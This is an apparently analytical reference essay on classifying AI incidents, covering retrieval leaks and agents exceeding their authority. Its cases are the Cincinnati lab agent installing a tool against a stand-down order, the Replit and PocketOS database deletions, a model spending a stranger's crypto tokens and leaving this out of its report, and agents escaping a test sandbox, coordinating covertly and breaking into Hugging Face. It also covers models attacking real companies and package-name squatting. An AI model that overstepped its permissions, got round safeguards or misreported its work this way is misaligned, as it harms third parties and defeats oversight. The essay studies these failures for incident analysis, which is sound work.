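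Datatilsynet endorsed the university's report but recommended a more specific assessment of the effects on privacy. It concluded that each organization has to make its own assessment, based on the data it holds and the tasks it wants Copilot to do. Oversharing is a good reason for this advice. The same assistant can leak salaries at one company and not at another, if only the first keeps them in a folder that too many employees can open. Certifying the product would not show a buyer whether its own files are overshared.

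In October 2025, Germany's DSK published guidance on retrieval systems for companies and public bodies that use them or plan to. *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, draws on this and on European guidance to list possible safeguards. They include strict access control, retrieval filters, checks on the source documents, and keeping logs to a minimum.

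Minimal logging makes leaks harder to investigate. Without a record of what the system retrieved and for whom, investigators may be unable to tell a leak from a lucky guess. The system could log each document's identifier and the result of the permission check, but not the text. This log would still show which employee had asked about which colleague, so the company would have to restrict access to it and delete it after a while.

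### Has a system that obeys faulty rules failed?

The employee in marketing got the salary file because the access rules allowed her to have it. Whether this counts as a failure of the assistant affects both who is blamed and which events are recorded in an incident database.

One answer is that the assistant did not fail, because its job was to respect the permissions it was given, and it did. An assistant that second-guessed those permissions would withhold files that people need, and its supplier cannot know what a company intended when it shared a folder years ago. The employee could already have opened the salary file by hand. Blaming the assistant may do harm if the company replaces it but leaves the folder shared.

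The other answer is that the company wanted its salaries kept private, but they weren't, and the permissions were part of the system it deployed. The assistant also made the old mistake more serious, because a file that nobody would have come across in a deep folder became the top result for a natural question. Suppliers can foresee this, since few large organizations have tidy permissions, and could warn customers before indexing a folder that everyone can open.

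Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "the system". In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the search software alone delivered correct service, because it followed the list of permitted readers. But if the system also includes the permissions and the people who maintain them, correct service means keeping the salary data from the employee, so the system failed.

The wider system is the better choice for an incident record, because the colleagues whose pay she saw are equally exposed whichever part was at fault, and the OECD's definition covers harm from an AI system's use as well as from its malfunction. The record should name the old sharing setting as the weakness, so that nobody tries to repair a search filter that works. A comparison of the quality of search products could fairly leave the case out.

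The salary file case involved a disclosure without a malfunction. In the Copilot label fault, the software broke a rule, but apparently nobody saw a document they were not meant to see. Counting only malfunctions or only disclosures would therefore miss one of the two cases.

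## Agents that exceed their authority

The salary file reached the wrong employee because the assistant had wider permissions than the company intended. An assistant that only answers questions can disclose such a file, but an agent with equally wide permissions can also delete, install, buy and send things, sometimes without being asked.

An action counts as agent escalation if it goes beyond what the responsible person approved, even if the agent's credentials allow it. The agent's main evidence of that approval is the wording of its task, which rarely covers everything the person doesn't want.

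### Permission and authority

An agent can have technical permission to do something without having the authority to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, as if it were that service. The token worked, but the user had asked for debugging and had not agreed to the use of the service's credentials.

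An agent can also have technical access that it isn't permitted to use. Another user asked the model to add fake users to a staging workspace, a copy of a system that developers keep for testing. The request was legitimate, but the part of the software that handles memberships refused access. An employee would normally report that the job needed someone with more access. The model instead opened an administrative connection and tried to write the memberships directly into the database, which the user had not approved. Both examples come from a simulation of engineering work, so no live system was at risk.

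Sometimes an instruction leaves the agent's authority unclear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. Read literally, the instruction may well cover them, but it's hard to believe the user wanted the alerts off.

Agent escalation is easy to confuse with some other problems:

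- Privilege escalation, in computer security, means gaining access rights that the system's owner never granted, as when an intruder turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. An agent can exceed its authority without gaining any new rights, because it often has too many to begin with.
- Clumsy use of a tool can do damage within the agent's remit. If a user asks an agent to edit a settings file and it leaves out a comma, the service may crash, but the user did approve the edit.
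- A bad order is the user's own mistake. A manager may tell an agent to delete a table of customers, wrongly believing it to be a spare copy.

An order is harder to judge when the user may not have the authority to give it. In the same simulation, a user asked for emergency changes and told the model to deploy them from a branch (a separate line of the code) that nobody had reviewed, although a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. The model rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy. OpenAI's monitor flagged the case as serious even though the user had clearly ordered the deployment. That seems right, because such safeguards exist partly to restrain users in a hurry.

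### Twelve minutes at the University of Cincinnati

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs one case of agent escalation from system logs. A research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati used six AI agents in its daily work. The primary agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled everyday operations and had unrestricted command-line access. An overseeing agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed work independently.

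Six hours before the incident, the lab's principal investigator showed both agents a new command-line tool. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The overseeing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the investigator agreed to wait. The overseeing agent then messaged the primary agent to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the message.

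Later the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for the day's insights. The agent replied that the lab's software was brittle, which was accurate, and that the tool was the solution. The investigator answered "continué", which in his usual mixture of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent wrote, in Spanish, that with his approval it would install the tool, and it ran the first command in the same turn, so he had no chance to correct it.

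| Step | What the agent tried | Result | Privilege level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary installation of the tool's add-ons, called skills | Stopped at a confirmation prompt that the agent could not answer | Project only |
| 2 | The same command with an option that skips the prompt | Installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry of existing ones | Project only, but destructive |
| 3 | Installation of the tool for the whole machine | Succeeded | Whole system |
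| 4 | Setting up the tool's access to accounts | Failed | Authentication |
| 5 | Installation of a system package with sudo, a command for acting as administrator | Refused | Administrator |

The log contains six commands, because the agent tried step 4 both before and after step 3. On the first attempt the machine could not find the tool's program, so the agent installed the tool for the whole machine. On the second attempt another Google program was missing, so the agent tried to install that as administrator, seven minutes after the first command. Two minutes later, twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the investigator asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop, which it did.

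About 18 hours after the incident, the overseeing agent found the machine-wide package in a routine review and removed it. It did not notice that the 107 skills were still on the disk or that the registry no longer listed any of the lab's 17 original skills. A forensic review found both problems three days after the incident. The original skills were intact, so the repair consisted of deleting the new folders and rebuilding the registry.

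Cuadros and Maiga attribute the partial success to the overseeing agent's independence. It ran on a different model, had not seen the thread, and worked at a different time. This may give independence too much credit, because the overseeing agent ran only when the investigator opened a session with it, and he had known about the installation since the twelfth minute. The primary agent had also sent the overseeing agent a message about the attempted installation at around the 18-hour mark. An overseer that checks the system the next day also can't prevent an action that takes twelve minutes.

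### Why the agent went ahead

The agent's standing guidelines conflicted. One was to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", and another was to "be resourceful before asking". Neither had priority and no rule mentioned installing software, so an agent could have been following the guidelines whether it asked first or went ahead.

The agent also treated an ambiguous reply as consent. Asking for permission is a weak safeguard if the agent also decides whether permission has been given. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behavior when it tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges, according to results that OpenAI published with its own. The model often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, the model identified the messages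 as automated in its written reasoning.

Another cause was that the refusal existed only as a message, which later text in the model's input could outweigh. The administrator command, by contrast, failed because the agent's account had no administrator rights, and nothing in the thread could change that. Cuadros and Maiga therefore recommend storing refusals as rules that software enforces. If such a rule had blocked the tool's installation, step 1 would have failed however the agent interpreted "continué". Someone would have to maintain those rules and lift them when the lab changed its mind.

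Clear instructions still help a great deal. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Even that rate may be too high for an action that nobody can undo.

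The agent in Cincinnati also treated each obstacle as a technical problem. It tried a more powerful command after a confirmation prompt, again after a missing program, and again after a failed login. Most obstacles in programming are technical problems, and a coding agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. But some obstacles are there because somebody wants the agent to ask before continuing, and the error message may look much the same.

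A stranger example comes from Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese news report on an incident that OpenAI disclosed. In June 2026 a model of the GPT-5.6 family had to deploy a program on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It needed test tokens, and the free services did not supply any. The model then did the following:

1. It wrote code to try out recovery phrases, which are strings of words that unlock a wallet, that had already appeared in public.
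2. It checked 362 addresses and found a wallet with enough tokens.
3. It considered in its reasoning whether using them would be unethical. It concluded that the wallet looked abandoned and that the tokens had no real value.
4. It spent the tokens, finished the task, and left the whole matter out of its final report.

OpenAI found out three months later, when it extended its monitoring to older records. The tokens belonged to someone else, although the model may have been right that the harm was tiny. OpenAI concluded that when a model judges that an action does little harm, it can treat that judgement as permission to act.

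The wallet also illustrates the danger of accessible credentials. An agent that can search files and run code will come across passwords and tokens that people left unsecured, and many of these grant more access than their owners remember. Such credentials largely determine how much damage an agent does when it exceeds its authority, though they don't explain why it does so.

### A thread written for people

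Cuadros and Maiga call the Cincinnati failure a directive weighting error. The agent had a general instruction to be proactive and a specific one not to install this tool. In their interpretation, the forwarded thread made the general instruction more salient, and that instruction outweighed the specific one. They call the wider pattern ambient persuasion, in which an agent takes an unauthorized action after encountering ordinary content that nobody wrote to manipulate it.

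They warn that one case establishes neither idea. The agent had recommended the tool six hours earlier, so the thread may only have revived that preference. They identified six persuasive features in the thread, including Google's name, easy installation commands and other people's enthusiasm, but concede that most technology announcements have such features. The logs showed no comparable incident in the previous two weeks with the same access, but two weeks is too short to tell much about how often this happens.

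A simpler explanation is that an agent with an unrestricted command line and contradictory guidelines will eventually install something it shouldn't. Cuadros and Maiga accept that this is partly right, but reply that loose permissions alone would not predict how the agent built up to the tool in its "insights", or how it appeared to ask for approval while already acting. But the agent had argued for installation before the second thread arrived, so its advocacy doesn't show that the thread caused anything. Testing whether the thread had an effect would require running the same agent many times under otherwise identical conditions, with the thread in half of the runs.

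Ambient persuasion differs from prompt injection, in which someone writes instructions to redirect a model. The thread contained installation commands that a reader could copy, but it was written for human developers, who could decide whether to run them, and the investigator forwarded it openly for discussion.

Hostile instructions and honest advice meant for somebody else both reach the model as text in its input, but they need different defences. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not catch a sincere announcement, and a filter that removed every installation command would also remove much of the documentation that a coding agent needs. Tests of resistance to attack don't show whether a model handles honest advice safely. In OpenAI's automated test, GPT-6 Astra's success rate against indirect prompt injection was 99.79%, but the test did not measure how often the model would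 act on such advice.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

According to Lemkin's posts, the agent then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The agent's claim was itself a hallucination, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

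The instruction was much clearer than the one in Cincinnati, where a reasonable person could have misread "continué". But the freeze, like the order to stand down, existed only as text.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's deletion of the live database unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode that would let the agent plan without changing code. Both measures enforce part of the user's instruction by limiting the agent's permissions, so that part holds even if the agent misreads the conversation.

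### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that a single request to the company's hosting provider, Railway, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

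Press accounts agree that the agent was working in a staging or test environment and encountered a credential mismatch. They differ or are vague on two points that matter for judging the agent's authority.

- The task: ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* refers to "routine tasks", while an article on the legal website Mondaq refers to resolving a routine issue. Neither explains what the job was, so a reader can't tell whether it included repairing credentials.
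- The credential: ITPro calls it an API token, a string that a program presents in place of a password, and does not explain where the agent got it. Mondaq calls it a password in one passage and a token in another, and reports that the agent found it in an unrelated file. Mondaq adds that the token's only purpose was to manage website domains, while the AI Incident Database describes it as broadly scoped.

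The two descriptions of the token's scope are compatible. Somebody created it for a narrow purpose, but according to Mondaq, Railway gave every token full powers. The token therefore permitted more than was authorized even before any agent used it. Mondaq also calls the deletion command "unauthenticated", which seems to conflict with the use of a token, but probably means that nobody had to confirm the command.

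PocketOS was out of action for more than 30 hours. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Before the incident, customers who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same request did not. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

Accounts differ on who or what failed. Crane blames systemic failures at two vendors as well as the agent. In a passage that Mondaq quotes, he denies that this is a story about "one bad agent or one bad API". Mondaq concludes that the AI is not the villain. It lists the token's excessive permissions, the lack of a confirmation step, the backups stored beside the original, and the lack of any requirement for human approval of destructive commands. Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells access controls,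 told ITPro that the incident was a failure of access control, not a hallucination problem.

These criticisms are correct but incomplete. With a 48-hour delay, the same deletion would have been a brief nuisance. PocketOS is also partly to blame for leaving the token where the agent could read it, although its staff may not have known that a token for managing domains could delete a database.

The agent still did something nobody had asked it to do. No account mentions an order to delete anything. The agent took a credential intended for another purpose and used it for a destructive action without checking the effects. If a developer had told it to delete a staging volume (a unit of storage) and it had deleted the live one by mistake, that would have been clumsy use of a tool. Mondaq compares the agent to an unsupervised contractor who takes a shortcut, but most employers would hold that contractor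 partly responsible, even if they had been careless with the keys themselves.

In an incident record, the unrequested deletion is therefore the trigger, and the token, the missing delay and the placement of the backups are weaknesses. If the record listed only an infrastructure failure, the case would be missing from any count of agents that exceeded their authority.

### What an agent's confession is worth

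When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane and much of the press called this a confession. The Replit agent similarly told Lemkin that it had panicked.

A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its input contains the rules, the command and a question from an unhappy user, and an apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation. No step reliably recovers what happened inside the model when it generated the command. Parts of a confession may still be checkable. If the PocketOS agent claims that it did not read Railway's documentation, the log of its tool calls can confirm that, though not whether it "guessed".

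The agent in Cincinnati gave two different accounts of the same twelve minutes. It told the overseeing agent that the installation had failed because a program was missing, and called for a better way to manage such programs. When the investigator later questioned it in a structured debrief, it described a "catastrophic error" and "motivated reasoning".

Cuadros and Maiga base their argument on the logs and treat the debrief as material to analyse. They also say that the agent's account is consistent with a directive weighting error. This adds very little support, because the debrief contains the phrase "critical weighting error". Either the agent's wording influenced the theory or the investigator's questions influenced the agent's wording, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

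### What OpenAI reports about its own models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi's summary of the revised version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should seek clarification as needed and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The revision also makes controlling side effects a principle that users can override. A user can therefore widen an agent's authority, though presumably only by making that clear.

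OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not explicitly and unambiguously forbidden as allowed. The company describes most of this behaviour as low in severity but notes that it can be much worse, as when earlier models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The GPT-6 Astra card compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of whether a model stays within its limits.

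| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning, such as an access-denied error | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

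In workplace tasks, the policy on when to ask cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of exceeding its authority by more than half but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect.

The simulated coding work is closer to normal use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn. It counted a flag as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags, about one in every 1,600 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day with GPT-6 Astra could expect about six serious flags daily.

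One flagged case could have led to others. A user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the repairs when certain conditions were met. The model allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent with very broad permissions would then have run every hour with no one checking it.

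These figures give qualified support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested its own product, and a language model simulated the tools' replies. In 9.6% of the coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding those tasks barely changed the comparison, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was also flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

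Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI later found that models that reason a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The 19% in the table may therefore overestimate what users would see. OpenAI also uses other models to search for failures that its fixed tests miss. This search found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and removed validation checks that blocked them.

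The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the model's October release after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, sometimes turned to external tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The details about scope come from the Journal's report, which included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

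Jain said the same model was less prone to "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. She told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If she is right, the persistence that makes an agent useful also makes it more likely to exceed its authority. But one model is weak evidence for a general trade-off, and GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor in these tests while becoming more capable.

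OpenAI published a card for the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If the obstacle was an access control and the agent got around it, the omission can hide the escalation from the user, who then can't object to it.

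## Cases that are hard to classify

The PocketOS agent damaged the company that was using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, although no person had told them to. Everyone would call this an attack if a person had done it, but the schemes that separate attacks from failures mostly assume that the attacker is a person.

### An attack that no person directed

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

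Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. Together they give this sequence:

1. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them to the flag.
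2. On 8 July agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.
3. Agents used weaknesses in the same store to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed.
4. From 11 to 13 July about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.
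5. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The agents gained nothing by looking for clues about the scoring software. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They went looking because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the software would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check. According to METR, the agents could have had a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

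### Attacker, failed system or both?

The agents could be called attackers because they did what intruders do, and often recognized that they shouldn't. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others gave harmful uploads innocent-sounding descriptions. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the break-in began, and over 90% of them joined the break-in. METR also searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

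This reasoning is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the agents wrote it before they acted. But METR's check of whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the break-in, and says that it can't rule out that the model misled METR.

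OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a byproduct of trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Avižienis and colleagues count reaching confidential information as a malicious objective, whether or not the intruder wants to damage anything. But they assume that a person has the objective, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to reach confidential information.

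The incident is best classified as both an attack on Hugging Face and a non-adversarial failure at OpenAI, because two systems went wrong. Hugging Face's servers misbehaved because somebody sent them crafted files. OpenAI's test went wrong because its agents exceeded their authority, and no outsider had supplied anything to make them do it.

The two companies also needed different repairs. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruder and close the holes, whoever was responsible. Blocking addresses would have done little for OpenAI, because its problem was that its agents would not give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

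Calling the agents the attacker can also draw attention away from the people who ran them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents using the software store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* sensibly lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the two parties harmed.

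The case is also hard to classify because the agents influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. If each agent is a separate system, this is close to prompt injection, because one agent wrote text that led another to misbehave. Unlike in ambient persuasion, the writer meant an agent to obey. But all the agents ran in OpenAI's test and were its responsibility, so it is simpler to treat them as a single system that failed.

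The evidence at Hugging Face alone could not have settled any of this. A criminal who ordered the same agents to break in would have left much the same traces on its servers. The AI-generated explanations in the OECD's monitor show how the description shifted over five days:

- On 20 July, before OpenAI had come forward, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) attributed the event to "malfunction or misuse".
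- On 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributed it to a malfunction during testing.
- On 25 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gave the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use".

The change from the first entry to the second was justified because OpenAI had supplied the missing information about who ran the agents and why. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. In this incident, OpenAI held nearly all of that, and the victim had only its own logs.

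### Agents that believed the target was fictional

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations across six runs. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

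Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and did not stop on that account.
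- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

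Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls them a malfunction due to misconfiguration. Both descriptions fit the start of each run well, because the testers had ordered an attack, set no limits on where to look, and given the model false information about where it was. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of their isolation and often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits.

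The operational reading gets weaker as the runs go on. Once Opus 4.7 had recognized a real company, the false instruction no longer explained why it continued. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is a poor excuse but perhaps an honest one. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get a phone number or the money to pay for one, then registered with a free email provider. Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in blaming a configuration error, and it was still arranging an outside review by METR when it gave its account.

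All six runs count as agent escalation, because nobody at Anthropic had approved a break-in at a real company. The record should list the false instruction and the open connection as weaknesses. It should also include the point at which the model had good evidence that the target was real, because otherwise it would not distinguish the model that stopped from the one that carried on.

How to classify the unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 depends on similar facts. An investigator would have to establish what task the AI system had, whether the person who set it had approved access to the portal, and whether anything in the model's input had directed it there. If someone planted an instruction to enter the portal, the event was an attack on the AI system as well as on the portal; otherwise, it belongs with the Hugging Face case.

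### Invented names that someone can register

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as PyPI. A model that writes code may tell them to install a package that does not exist. Normally this hallucination is harmless, because the installation fails with an error. But anyone can register the unused name and publish harmful code under it.

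In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and found that about 20% of the recommended packages did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates could be very different. Models also often repeat the names they invent, which is more worrying for security. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same requests ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary questions, note the names it invents, and register them.

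Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso, tested part of this method in 2024 by registering an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The test showed what an attacker could do, but the package was harmless, and neither study documents a criminal using the method on a real victim.

The package that Mythos 5 published comes close to being an example of an exploited hallucination, but its name came from a document in the test. The document instructed a fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist, so Mythos 5 registered the name and put harmful code behind it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages to check them for malware, so it had not acted on anyone's mistaken advice. Mythos 5 used credentials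 from that system to get further into the company's systems. The incident shows how quickly a harmful package can reach strangers, but it provides little evidence of how many programmers would install one because a model had suggested it.

The classification of such a case changes over time. Before anyone registers the package name that the model hallucinated, the case is a hallucination and at most a hazard. Once a criminal registers the name and a programmer installs the package, it becomes an attack that exploits the hallucination. The criminal has only prepared for a mistake the model was going to make anyway, whereas someone who uses prompt injection makes the model misbehave.

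It may be hard to prove that a model was involved. Criminals also register misspellings of popular packages and wait for people to type them. The registry's records would look much the same whether a model made up the name or a person mistyped it, so an investigator would need the programmer's conversation with the model to tell which happened.

### Bad advice that a person follows

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed bad advice from an AI agent. The case does not fit well under agent escalation, even though an agent was involved, because the agent only wrote a suggestion and the engineer acted on it. In that respect it is more like the case of the lawyers who filed invented court decisions than the PocketOS deletion.

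Three classifications are defensible, depending on details that an incident record should contain:

- If the suggestion rested on a false or unsupported claim, for example that a certain command was harmless, the failure was a hallucination.
- If the agent gave its advice somewhere it had no approval to post, that was a small escalation, whether or not the advice was any good.
- If the advice was correct for the question asked and the engineer applied it to the wrong system, the mistake was mainly the engineer's.

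The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes such cases because it covers harm that an AI system leads to indirectly. Some people would still leave them out of incident records because a human made the final decision. But a company could then turn every escalation into a human error by having an employee paste in the agent's commands, even though the commands would be just as dangerous.

The engineer's role still affects which fix would work. Tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped, because the change relied on the engineer's permissions. Requiring a second person to approve risky changes might have helped, provided that person did not ask the same agent.

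### A weakness that nobody has exploited

A database could record EchoLeak as an attack, because researchers crafted an input, or only as a vulnerability or hazard, because it has no known victim. Often only the supplier has logs that could show whether there was a victim, and the answer can change later. A record should therefore give the date someone last checked for victims, since "no known victim" means less a week after disclosure than after a year and a search of the logs.

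Attack research mixes demonstrations with real events. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and identified 284 distinct attacks. The sources include academic papers, security advisories and incident reports, and the review merges descriptions of the same mechanism. The 284 are therefore methods of attack, and the number of times anyone has used them could be far higher or lower. The review records the context and strength of the evidence separately for each attack, so readers can tell a laboratory result from a real event.

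### Questions to ask in order

The questions below are this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. They apply to one system at a time, so an event that involves two systems needs two passes.

1. Did anyone craft an input or tamper with a component to bring this about? If so, it was an attack on that system. If an agent did it without a person's direction, the record should say so, and the remaining questions then apply to the agent.
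2. Did the user want the harm? If so, it was misuse. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a company is misusing a system that works.
3. If neither, was the fault in the content, the disclosure or the action? These correspond to hallucination, retrieval leakage and agent escalation.

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer to the first two. An attack needs a second label if it relied on a failure that would have happened without the attacker. For example, models invent package names even when no attacker is waiting to register them, so an attack that exploits those names gets two labels. EchoLeak gets only one because Copilot would not have sent out private data without the attacker's email.

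| Case | Crafted input or tampering? | Did the user want the harm? | Fault | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | By agents, undirected | No | Action | Agent escalation at OpenAI; attack on Hugging Face |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | By an agent, undirected | No | Action | Agent escalation at Anthropic; attack on the company |
| Mythos 5's package | By an agent, undirected | No | Action | Agent escalation at Anthropic; attack on those who ran it |
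| A criminal registers a name that models invent | By a person | No | Content | Attack; hallucination |
| Advice at Meta | No | No | Content | Hallucination, if the advice was false or unsupported |
| EchoLeak | By researchers | No | None without the email | Attack, demonstrated only |

The two Anthropic cases have "no" in the third column because the testers wanted a simulated attack on a fictional company, not a real break-in.

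### One label or several

Many schemes allow only one label for each incident. Truong-Le and colleagues use a careful version of this, giving each attack one primary class based on the mechanism that decided the outcome and recording the target, delivery route, attacker's goal and impact in separate fields. They split a compound incident into separate records, each with its own primary class, if it contains more than one causal process. Passing through several stages or doing several kinds of damage isn't enough to split it.

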